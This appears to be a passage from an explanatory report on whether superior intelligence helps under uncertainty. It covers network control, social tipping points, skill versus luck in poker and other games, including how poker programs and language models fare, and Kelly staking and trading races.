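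Suppose a strategist plans to raise only tank 1 of the leaky tanks with the least control effort, believing the decay rates are 1 and 1.01. If the second rate is really 1.02, about 1% higher, tank 2 ends 0.98 units below normal, an error almost as large as the intended change. If the believed rates are 1 and 2, and the second is again 1% too low, tank 2 ends only 0.01 units off. A rival who measures more accurately therefore has a large advantage when the tanks are nearly alike, but very little when they are clearly different.

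Watching the network and correcting mistakes along the way would help, but a few nodes may not be enough for that either. Yan and colleagues showed in their work on control energy that the changes hardest to produce through a given set of nodes are also the hardest to detect through them. A strategist who watches and acts through the same few nodes will probably be least certain about the changes that take the most energy to correct.

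A less capable rival can avoid much of this difficulty with better access. Someone with a separate pump for tank 1 can raise its level without knowing anything about tank 2. This limits how far superior intelligence can make up for a lack of means, but intelligence still helps in deciding which access to acquire. In the 20-node chain, adding a second driver at the eleventh node cut the worst-case energy by a factor of a million, while adding it at the second node would have cut it only by a factor of five.

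## Can a small intervention tip a society or an economy?

Most reformers and generals hope that one change, made in one place, will spread through a society without their having to control everyone. This can happen when each person who adopts a habit, belief or product makes the next person more likely to adopt it. Past a tipping point, the change keeps spreading without outside help. A strategist who could find such points in advance could get large results with little effort, much as a controller can steer a chaotic system with tiny corrections.

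### Choosing the lever and the direction

Donella Meadows, an American scientist who built computer models of the world economy, ranked twelve places to intervene in a system in *Leverage Points* (1999). The first has the most leverage:

| Rank | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attachment to any one worldview | Being willing to drop a basic belief |
| 2 | The worldview behind the system | The belief that growth is good |
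| 3 | The system's goal | Profit or public health |
| 4 | Its ability to reorganise itself | Freedom to experiment |
| 5 | Its rules | Laws and penalties |
| 6 | Who gets which information | Published pollution figures |
| 7 | Reinforcing feedback | Savings that earn interest |
| 8 | Balancing feedback | A thermostat |
| 9 | Delays | The time it takes to build a power station |
| 10 | Physical structure | The layout of roads |
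| 11 | Buffers | The size of a reservoir |
| 12 | Numbers | Tax rates and subsidies |

Meadows thought that people spend nearly all their effort on the numbers at the bottom of her ranking, which seldom change how a system behaves. To illustrate the value of information, she retold a story about identical Dutch houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall, where the family saw it every day. Families with the meter in the hall used about 30% less electricity. Meadows called her ranking tentative, and it rests on her experience with models rather than a systematic test.

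She also passed on a warning from Jay Forrester, a computer modeller she had worked with at MIT, that people often know where the lever is but push it hard in the wrong direction. Her main example was economic growth, which world leaders treat as the answer to poverty and environmental damage, while Forrester's model suggested that much of that growth should slow. Economists dispute that model, but the warning applies more widely. A sensitive system amplifies mistakes as well as good decisions, so finding the lever helps only a strategist who also knows which way to push.

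*Sensitive intervention points in the post-carbon transition* (Farmer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019) proposed looking for small interventions that could have large effects on carbon emissions. It distinguishes a kick, which changes the system's current state, from a shift, which changes its rules. Subsidising solar panels is a kick. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 was a shift, because it set a legal target for 2050 and created an independent committee to check each government's progress.

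Farmer and colleagues also gave climate activism and accounting rules as examples. In 2017 the oil company Total reported that lowering its assumed oil price from $80 to $72 a barrel would reduce the value of its assets by over $4 billion and halve its profits. They therefore think a modest change in disclosure rules could move a lot of investment away from fossil fuels.

Others made similar proposals. In 2020 Ilona Otto and colleagues asked experts to identify social tipping points for the climate, and their list included ending fossil-fuel subsidies and building carbon-neutral cities. The journalist David Roberts (2020), in *Social tipping points are the only hope for the climate*, argued that gradual change could no longer meet the Paris climate targets. Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues (2025), in *Positive Tipping Points*, advise policymakers to favour behaviour that is easy to copy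 and products that are easy to mass-produce, because these have the strongest reinforcing feedback.

The proposed interventions are not always small. Farmer and colleagues report that the cost of solar power fell by 10% a year from 1990 while deployment grew by 26% a year. At those rates, the cost halved in about six and a half years, while deployment grew more than fourfold.

### A crowd on the edge of a riot

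In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed that a tiny difference can determine what a crowd does. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Raising the threshold of 1 to 2 increases the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot then ends with one rioter, because the first person still breaks the window and nobody is willing to be second.

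A small intervention can therefore decide the outcome, but choosing the right one requires knowing the thresholds. Suppose the police can lead one person away from the first crowd before anything happens. If they know the thresholds, they can remove the person with threshold 0 and prevent the riot. Removing the person with threshold 60 would still leave 60 rioters, because everyone with a lower threshold would still join. Police who choose at random will face 49.5 rioters on average.

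Starting a stalled riot takes less knowledge. In the second crowd, persuading any one more person to join would set off the other 98, so the organiser needn't know whom to ask. But an organiser who doesn't know the thresholds can't tell that one person is enough, and another crowd might need 20.

Knowing how thresholds are distributed across a city doesn't help much in predicting whether a particular crowd will riot. Granovetter imagined a city where all thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of the crowds would have nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% would have exactly one person with threshold 0 but nobody with threshold 1. So about half of the crowds would produce at most one rioter. Everyone would riot in fewer than 3% of the crowds, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's distribution exactly.

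Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When their standard deviation was below about 12.2, at most about six people rioted, but just above that value, nearly everyone did. If an organiser surveyed 100 people from a large population, and all of them knew and honestly reported their thresholds, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 0.9. That error is too large to distinguish 12, at which about 4% of the population would join, from 12.5, at which nearly everyone would. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would require surveying about 7,400 people.

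Friendships make prediction harder still. Suppose a person joins when half the crowd is rioting, but gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, including 15 of this person's 20 friends, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. When Granovetter's team added friendships to the first crowd in simulations, the riot usually shrank from 100 people to one. The organiser would therefore need to know who is friends with whom, as well as each person's threshold.

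### How large must a committed minority be?

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested for a tipping point by putting 194 people into ten small online societies of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name.

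In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the other members had adopted the new name by the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25–31%, and a majority adopted the new name every time, usually a large one. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The result fitted a model in which people choose the name most likely to pay off, judging by their recent rounds. In that model, the size of the minority needed to tip a group depends on how many rounds people remember. Centola and colleagues estimated that number from the behaviour of the same ten groups, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made beforehand would have been.

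The experiment also gives little support to the idea that a small push can tip a large society. In the model, the tipping point is a fixed share of the population, so if that share is a quarter, a city of one million needs 250,000 people who never waver. The last recruit may change the outcome, but only after someone has recruited the other 249,999. A government can sometimes supply such a minority. Centola and colleagues mention research suggesting that the Chinese government gives people incentives to join online discussions anonymously and steer the conversation away from complaints.

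Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure. *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, an essay about how activists and journalists have used the figure, argues that the experiment gives very little evidence about issues people care about. The participants had no reason to be attached to a made-up name for a face. In an extended version of the model, a slightly larger minority could still win over people who favoured the old convention, but the experiment didn't test this.

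Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed a wider range of studies and found an average tipping point of 24% in models and 27% in empirical work, with a range from 10% to 43%. An organiser with 20% of the population committed might therefore have twice the number needed, or less than half the number needed. The averages come from cases in which a minority's norm became the majority's, so they don't measure how likely a minority of that size is to succeed. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) likewise describes a tipping point of 20–30% as typical, but says it depends on the structure of the network and how people think.

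### Does it help to recruit influential people?

A strategist who can't recruit a quarter of society might look for a few people whom many others follow. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) tested this approach in simulated populations of 10,000. In the main simulations, people adopted an idea once about 18% of those who influenced them had adopted it. Each cascade began with one person, and the study compared cascades started by someone in the most influential 10% with those started by an average person.

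The outcome depended mostly on how densely the network was connected. In a sparse network, the idea soon ran out of people to reach. In a dense one, a single adopter was too small a share of anyone's contacts to persuade them. Someone with five influencers will follow one adopter, because one fifth is more than the 18% threshold, but someone with six will wait for two. Large cascades were possible only between these extremes, in what Watts and Dodds call the cascade window, where almost anyone could start one.

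Inside the window, influential people usually had only a modest advantage. In networks where the average person influenced three others, influential people influenced about six, but the cascades they started were barely larger. It mattered more that enough people would follow a single adopter and were connected to one another. Once the idea had spread among them, it reached almost everyone else. *The Power of Being Influenced*, in Science News, reports that Dodds compared this to a forest fire, which depends more on the state of the forest than on the match that starts it.

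The main exceptions came near the edges of the window. In some simulations, Watts and Dodds let a few people influence far more others than usual, up to 119 in one network. At the lower edge, these influential people directly influenced about six times as many others as average people did, but started cascades more than ten times as large. Choosing the right people therefore helps little when anyone can start a cascade, not at all when nobody can, and most when conditions are only just good enough for the idea to spread.

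These simulations cover only personal influence, not the influence of a newspaper or a celebrity. But their results are consistent with the advice Everall and colleagues draw from their review, which is to recruit people with moderate views and moderate positions in the network rather than rely on the best-connected ones. The driver nodes of a network also tend not to be its hubs.

### Predicting a hit and manufacturing one

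Knowing what people like may not be enough to predict what will become popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they wanted. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

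The same songs did well in some worlds and badly in others. Songs that were popular with the people who chose independently rarely did very badly, and unpopular ones rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers made the counts more prominent in a second experiment, by listing the songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues concluded that prediction in such markets has limits "irrespective of how much skill or information one has".

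A good judge of music could still avoid the worst songs, but that skill helped less the more people copied one another. This supports the claim that unpredictability narrows a smarter side's advantage, at least when that side can only watch and predict.

A side that can change what people see can sometimes create a hit. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, researchers reversed the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the whole market, partly because the very best songs recovered. Creating a hit this way requires access to the ranking, and the side with that access need not be the smarter one.

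### Why tipping points are easier to name afterwards

People usually identify tipping points after the change has happened. In an interview quoted by The Society Pages, Watts said that after a trend takes off "you can always find the people with whom it started". He asked why those people, if they were special, didn't start all the other trends too.

Even formal definitions can depend on hindsight. Everall and colleagues place the tipping point where adoption is accelerating fastest, which nobody can identify until the acceleration has begun to fall. They also note that researchers use the term inconsistently and that some systems may have no tipping point at all. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term oversimplifies very different processes in nature and society. A change can be fast without crossing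 a threshold, and in that case a small early push would have made little difference.

Real thresholds are also hidden. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1989 that people who dislike a government often pretend to support it, so it can look secure to both its leaders and its opponents until shortly before it falls. A cleverer analyst has little advantage when the same pretense misleads both sides, although secret polling or surveillance might reveal more of the truth.

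Thresholds also change, because they depend on what people expect to gain or lose by joining. In Granovetter's first crowd, if a larger police presence raises every threshold by one, nobody starts the riot. The police can prevent it without knowing anyone's threshold. If the organiser then sends in one outsider to break a window, all 100 people join again. Each side can easily undo the other's move, so acting last may matter more than understanding the crowd better.

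### Has anyone found a tipping point in advance?

In the laboratory experiments reported in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler found a model that accurately predicted when groups would abandon one norm for another. According to a working-paper version, participants' preferences changed gradually, so they had to weigh the benefits of a new norm against the pressure to conform. Groups often kept a harmful norm because people wanted to avoid the cost of switching. But the researchers had designed the incentives, so they knew far more about the participants' reasons for switching than a strategist would know about those of people in a real society.

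The best field evidence comes from an experiment on bullying that Farmer and colleagues cite as an excellent example of intervention design. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016), in *Changing climates of conflict*, mapped the social networks of 56 American schools with about 24,000 students. In half of the schools, chosen at random, they encouraged 20 to 32 students per school to take a public stand against conflict. Disciplinary reports of conflict fell by about 30% compared with the other schools. The effect was stronger when the group included more of the students who received the most attention from their peers.

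This shows that a good map can help an actor choose people in advance, and it is a reason not to dismiss influential people altogether. However, the researchers did not predict a threshold and then push a school across it. A 30% fall over one year is valuable, but it doesn't show that the schools had tipped into a new state that would last without further help.

Alkemade and colleagues say that solar power has passed a tipping point worldwide, and that Norway's car market passed one in its shift to electric cars around 2012. Norway had subsidised electric cars and let them use carpool lanes, while batteries improved worldwide. These were large, sustained efforts. A government that subsidises a product for long enough will push it past its tipping point, if there is one, even without knowing where that point is.

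Foresight could still have helped investors choose which technology to support. Farmer and colleagues report that solar modules cost less than one six-thousandth of what they cost in 1956, while nuclear power costs at least as much as it did sixty years ago. An investor who recognised early that solar costs respond to investment would have had an advantage over one who treated all technologies alike. That advantage comes from knowing where reinforcing feedback is strong, which is easier to learn than exactly when a system will tip.

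The Climate Change Act is the closest political example. A small group of campaigners, academics and members of parliament recognised a rare period of agreement between the parties and used it to draft the Act, which passed almost unanimously. But that vote also suggests that support was already broad, and the fall in British emissions over the next decade does not by itself show how much the Act contributed. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that none of their four examples came from an explicit attempt to apply the science of complex systems.

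Methods for finding tipping points are still at an early stage. *From niches to norms*, a review of attempts to tip behaviour to help the climate, relies on laboratory and online experiments to judge whether such attempts work. *Designing social tipping interventions* calls the systematic design of such interventions a key challenge. Alkemade and colleagues offer a procedure that includes comparing a system with similar ones that have already tipped, but they say better indicators are needed to tell how close a system is to tipping.

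None of these cases outside the laboratory shows an actor measuring how close a society was to a tipping point and then tipping it with a small push. The successful actors chose a promising place or a good moment to act, and most of them also needed a lot of money or many committed people.

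## Does luck in a game protect the weaker player?

Skill is easier to tell from luck in games than in revolutions or hurricanes, which nobody can rerun, because people play games millions of times under fixed rules. If luck protects weaker competitors anywhere, it should do so in games like poker and backgammon.

### Separating skill from luck

One way to test for skill is to check whether results repeat. In a game of pure luck, last year's winners would do no better this year than anyone else. Croson, Fishman and Pope applied this test to players who had reached the last 18 of a major poker tournament. According to *Beyond Chance* (2015), they found that earlier finishes predicted later ones and that the players differed in skill about as much as professional golfers do.

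Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, objected that such data can make boldness look like skill. A player who takes large risks is eliminated early more often, but has more chips than usual when they reach the last 18. Records that leave out the early eliminations make that player look better than a cautious one with the same average winnings.

Another way is to compare ratings. The Elo system, which chess players use, predicts that a player rated D points above an opponent will win with probability

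1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The winner of each game gains points and the loser gives them up. When luck matters a lot, even the best players lose often, so ratings stay close together. The economists Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler compared the spread of ratings across more than four million online games. As a yardstick, they also replaced every second chess result with a coin toss. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) gives the standard deviations, and the Elo formula turns them into chances of winning:

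| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Chance of beating a player one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | over 170 | about 73% |
| Chess with half the results tossed | 45 | 56% |
| Poker and skat (a German card game) | at most 30 | at most 54% |

*ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) also reports that backgammon ranked equal to skat and above poker in the same study.

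One research team concluded that a single game of poker or skat is more than half luck. But over about 100 games, a poker player one standard deviation better than the opponent has roughly a 75% chance of winning more games.

The spread also depends on who is playing. *Ludometrics* (2018) describes measuring a game by the longest possible line of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. The line might have 10 to 15 players for chess and only two or three for the dice game Yahtzee. If only grandmasters played chess, its line would be much shorter, and chess would look like a game of luck.

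### What skill earned at the World Series of Poker

Levitt and Miles used complete entry lists for the 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series of Poker, so their data included the players who lost. Before looking at the results, they marked 720 of the 32,496 players as highly skilled, based on published rankings and earlier results. These players earned an average return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. Much of that gap came from one very large tournament, the Main Event, without which the skilled players gained 9.8% and the others lost 13.8%.

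The difference was much harder to see in individual results. Levitt and Miles compared pairs of players in the same tournament, which they could do only when at least one of the two won a prize, and the skilled player finished ahead only 54.9% of the time. About 90% of entrants in a typical tournament win nothing, and skilled players won prizes only 12% more often than average, so even they lost their entry fee in roughly eight tournaments out of nine.

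One measure of skill was a past win in a World Series tournament, but the 311 players who had one lost 14.3% of their fees, almost as much as the unskilled group. A single victory over hundreds of opponents is evidently weak evidence of skill.

### Why hidden cards differ from dice

In backgammon, both players see the whole board and neither knows the next roll, so the best move is the one with the best average result. In poker, each player knows something the other doesn't, so both also have to avoid giving information away. As Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain, the value of an action in such games depends on how often the player takes it.

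Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 chips in the middle. Ann is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and Bob can't tell which. She can bet another 100 or give up. If she bets, Bob can match the bet or fold, which means conceding the chips in the middle. Ann always bets her good hands, so her only choice is how often to bluff with the bad ones:

| How often Ann bluffs | Bob's best reply to a bet | Ann's average winnings |
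|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 50 |
| Half the time | Either | 75 |
| Always | Match it | 50 |

Bluffing at random half the time earns Ann 50% more than either predictable strategy, whatever Bob does. But if Bob can tell from her face which bets are bluffs, her average falls to 25. Hidden information therefore benefits players who are skilled at mixing their actions and at working out what an opponent holds.

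Unpredictable play also adds luck. If Ann never bluffs and Bob always folds, the standard deviation of her winnings is 50 chips. If she bluffs half the time and Bob matches half her bets, it rises to about 97 chips.

In some games this kind of mixing protects a weaker player completely. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random will break even on average against any opponent. Two-player poker also has an unbeatable mixture, but it is far too complicated for anyone to memorise, and players usually lose money by departing from it.

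### How poker programs look for that mixture

Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium: neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows it can't lose on average, provided the players take turns in each seat. Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus searched for an approximate equilibrium in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points:

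1. Shrink the game by treating similar hands and similar bets as the same.
2. Play this smaller game against itself, starting at random. After each hand, work out how much better or worse each alternative action would have done. Add the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and choose actions with higher regret more often. The average strategy gradually approaches an equilibrium.
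3. In a real match, recalculate the later part of each hand in finer detail, making sure that the opponent gains nothing from the change.
4. Overnight, work out better replies to the bet sizes that opponents have used most to probe for weaknesses.

Libratus mostly didn't try to exploit its opponents' mistakes, because a player who departs from equilibrium to do that becomes exploitable too.

### How many hands does an edge need?

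In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker against four leading professionals over 20 days. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand). Brown and Sandholm put the probability of winning by that much through luck alone at 0.0002.

That probability implies that the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds. Libratus's edge, its average advantage per hand, was 0.147, so luck in one hand was about 95 times as large. Since luck grows only with the square root of the number of hands, n, the expected lead reaches twice the standard deviation of luck when

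n = (2 × 14/0.147)², or about 36,000 hands.

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, say that strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. With the same luck per hand, that edge would need about 310,000 hands. The chance of being ahead grows slowly:

| Hands played | Edge of 14.7 per 100 hands | Edge of 5 per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 51% |
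| 1,000 | 63% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 64% |
| 120,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |

In 2019, Pluribus, a program by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, beat professionals at six-player poker. Over 10,000 hands at tables with five humans, it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and the probability of winning that much by luck alone was 0.021 (Facebook AI, 2019). This implies a standard error of about 2.5, so the true edge could have been much smaller or nearly twice as large. Even this much certainty required a statistical correction for good luck, such as strong cards, which cut the number of hands needed about tenfold. Facebook AI notes that without the correction, top professionals commonly show a loss over 10,000 hands.

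In a second test, three professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best human player of this form of poker, lost 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error was 1.0, so we can't tell from this result whether he or the program was better.

### Where machines stand now

Programs have since mastered games with much more hidden information. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that good play requires so much randomness that competent players beat top ones more often than in chess. The paper's program, Ataraxos, still won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history. Niemeijer had three weeks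 to adapt to the program, which couldn't adapt to him. Ataraxos also beat three leading players at Barrage Stratego, a faster version in which luck has more effect on a single game.

A superhuman program can still lose often. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) built a program for an online strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, so the second player still won 36% of their games. At that rate, the program would beat the second player in about 75% of best-of-five matches and 98% of best-of-51 matches.

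Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon was an early success for programs that learn by playing themselves, and it came close to the best humans in the 1990s. *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions it as a forerunner of the Go program AlphaGo. Today's best backgammon players use stronger programs to find their own mistakes, but the dice still let a competent human win single games against such a program.

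General-purpose language models are weaker at poker than programs built for it. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a 2025 contest between nine of these models. But each model played only about 3,800 hands. Shorter tests can be almost meaningless. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports 100-hand tests against the poker program Slumbot, in which the small model Qwen3-4B won an average of 1.5 big blinds a hand and the much larger GPT-5 lost 0.7. If results varied as much from hand to hand as in the Libratus match, each average had a standard error of about 1.4 big blinds.

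In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test. They had ten models play 180,000 hands of poker each, and repeated every series of deals with the players' cards swapped. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of these models at chess, which has no luck or hidden information, but its strength did not carry over to poker, which has both, and it lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

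All the language models that Provost and colleagues tested in March 2026 lost to a superhuman poker program. GPT-5.3 did best, losing about 16 big blinds per 100 hands after a correction for luck. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136, more than twice as much as a player who folds every hand. The models randomised too little. For example, before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands, so a clever opponent could guess what it held.

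*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 advice that poker experts had written for each type of situation. Its losses to the same program fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

### Who controls the luck?

Competitors can choose how much luck affects the result. An ice hockey team that is a goal behind near the end of a game often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes both teams more likely to score, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

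The skill-plus-noise model from the start of this report shows why the weaker side benefits from more variance, meaning more scatter in results that isn't due to skill. With a skill gap of 1 and noise of 1 on each side, the weaker side wins 24% of single rounds. If it raises its own noise to 5, it wins 42%. Raising its noise would still help if doing so lowered its average score by up to 2.6 points. The weaker side has the easier task because the stronger side can reduce only its own noise.

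Real opponents can sometimes refuse the gamble. Provost and colleagues included a crude player that bet all its chips on every hand. It lost 3.8 big blinds a hand, far more than any language model, because its opponent could lose little by folding weak cards and wait for strong ones. In a single winner-take-all match, though, this player would still have a chance, since random cards beat strong ones perhaps a third of the time.

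The stronger side sometimes benefits from more variance. Levitt and Miles explain that tournament prizes rise steeply near the top, so professionals gain more from occasional victories than from many small prizes. Against a field of hundreds, even the best player is unlikely to come first and may do well to take risks. Just before the prizes begin, players with few chips often become too cautious because they want to survive long enough to win something, so players with many chips can play aggressively against them.

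### The paradox of skill

Luck can decide more of the results as everyone gets better. The writer Michael Mauboussin popularised the name "paradox of skill" for this effect. What matters is how much competitors differ in skill, not how skilled they are. If skill varies among them with standard deviation S, and luck varies with standard deviation L, then luck's share of the variation in results is

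L²/(L² + S²).

When luck and skill vary equally, luck accounts for half the variance in results. If training and competition then halve the differences in skill, luck accounts for 80%, even if every player has improved.

In *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of poker*, Lambrecht (2020) found a small effect of this kind in online poker. In fast two-player matches with a $3.50 entry fee, a player in the top 1% beat one in the bottom 1% in 54.4% of matches. With a $60 fee, the figure was 54.1%. Lambrecht suggests that players at higher stakes have more experience and all play closer to the best possible strategy.

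The paradox can also hide how much room for improvement remains. Margins between the best human Stratego players were extremely thin, so an observer might have concluded that luck decided most games at the top. Ataraxos then scored 85% against the best of them, counting each draw as half a win. The margins were thin because the experts were about equally good, even though much stronger play was possible.

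### One big bet or many small ones

Suppose two players start with equal reserves and bet one unit each round until one of them has everything. The stronger player wins 55% of rounds. The size of the reserves then makes a great difference to who wins in the end:

| Each player's reserves | Stronger player's chance of winning everything |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 55% |
| 5 units | 73% |
| 10 units | 88% |
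| 20 units | 98% |

Online poker shows the same pattern. Lambrecht compared regular matches, where each player starts with 1,500 chips, with fast matches, where each starts with 500 but the compulsory bets are the same. The top player's chance of beating the bottom player was 66.9% in regular matches and 54.4% in fast ones. To have a 75% chance of winning most of a series, the top player needed five regular matches but 59 fast ones. Fast matches also allow less time to think, so starting with fewer chips may not explain the whole difference.

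Larger reserves can protect a weaker player even in a long contest. If the stronger player in the example has only 5 units and the weaker has 50, the stronger goes broke 37% of the time despite being more likely to win each round.

Luck protects the weaker player best when the contest has few rounds and everything is at stake at once, or when the stronger player can't survive a run of losses. It gives little protection over many rounds if the stronger player can keep each bet small relative to its reserves, give up bad positions at little loss and risk more on good ones. A weaker player who can choose the format is therefore better off with a single decisive game.

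## What is a small forecasting edge worth in a noisy market?

The poker program Libratus had an edge per hand of only about a hundredth of the typical swing from luck, but over 120,000 hands that was enough to beat the professionals. Similarly, traders who forecast prices slightly better than chance need many trades for their edge to outweigh luck. But they also have to decide how much of their capital to risk on each trade, and their edge may shrink as they use it.

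### How much to stake

Suppose a trader correctly predicts whether a price will rise or fall 51% of the time, and wins or loses whatever they stake. They would lose everything at the first mistake if they staked all their capital, but would gain little from their edge if they staked almost none. In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of capital to stake so that it grows fastest in the long run.

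If the trader stakes a fraction f, a win multiplies capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the average growth per bet is

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

where p is the chance of being right. Growth is fastest where the slope is zero, at p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving this gives f = 2p − 1, or 2% of capital when p is 0.51. Growth is then about 0.0002 per bet. Over 10,000 independent bets this adds up to 2, so the trader's capital typically grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Larger stakes do worse:

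| Stake | Growth per bet | Typical capital after 10,000 bets (start = 1) | Chance of ending with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 4.5 | 7% |
| 2% | 0.00020 | 7.4 | 16% |
| 4% | about 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 6% | −0.00060 | 0.002 | 84% |
| 10% | −0.0030 | almost nothing | 99.9% |

A trader who stakes 6% is right as often as one who stakes 2%, but usually loses nearly everything. Hsieh (2017) points out in *On Kelly Betting* that a bettor who maximised expected wealth would stake as much as allowed, however small the edge. As in the repeated coin toss, a few enormous fortunes would raise the average while most bettors went broke.

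Even a trader who always bets the Kelly stake has about a one in two chance of losing half the starting capital at some point. Halving the stake reduces that chance to about one in eight and keeps three quarters of the growth rate.

Traders also need to know how large their edge is. If this trader believed the figure was 52%, the rule would give a stake of 4%, and growth would disappear. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends staking less than the rule gives when the edge may be an overestimate. Checking the edge is slow, because it takes about 10,000 bets before a 51% record is two standard errors above coin-tossing.

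Small differences in skill matter a great deal, because the best growth rate is roughly half the square of 2p − 1. A rival who is right 52% of the time and stakes 4% would typically multiply capital about 3,000 times over the same 10,000 bets. One extra correct forecast in every hundred would leave the rival with about 400 times as much as the first trader, even though almost every individual result would still be luck.

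### Many bets at once

In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold proposed a rule that fund managers call the fundamental law of active management. New Frontier Advisors (2019) give it as

IR ≈ IC × √BR.

IR, the information ratio, is a fund's return above its benchmark divided by how much that excess return typically fluctuates. IC is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and what happens. BR, or breadth, is the number of independent bets.

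The square root appears for the same reason as in poker, where luck adds up more slowly than an edge. If the trader with 51% accuracy stakes one unit each time, the average gain per bet is 0.02 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1, so after n bets the ratio between them is 0.02√n:

| Independent bets | Expected gain ÷ standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 51% |
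| 100 | 0.2 | 58% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 98% |
| 40,000 | 4 | over 99.99% |

With enough bets, a tiny edge makes a forecaster almost certain to come out ahead, but only if the bets are independent. A manager who picks 500 companies because they should all benefit from falling interest rates has in effect made a single bet on interest rates. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of bets makes 10,000 bets equivalent to only about 99 independent ones, and cuts the chance of being ahead from 98% to 58%. Adding more bets would never make them equivalent to more than 100. *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha* (Kraut, Michaud and Michaud, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion about funds whose bets depend on shared factors.

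### Races lasting a few microseconds

High-speed trading firms are among the traders who make the most small bets. When the price of a stock-market future jumps in Chicago, related securities elsewhere are briefly available at the old price, and the first firm to buy them makes a profit. Economists call this latency arbitrage. All the competing firms can see the same news, so winning depends more on speed than judgement.

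Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data leave out orders that arrive too late, so they don't show who lost. The researchers obtained every message about the shares in the FTSE 350 index over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed ones.

Firms raced to trade the average FTSE 100 share 537 times a day, or about once a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, though the average race was worth only about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races.

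Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other investors about 0.5 basis points, or 50p for every £10,000 traded. That would come to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

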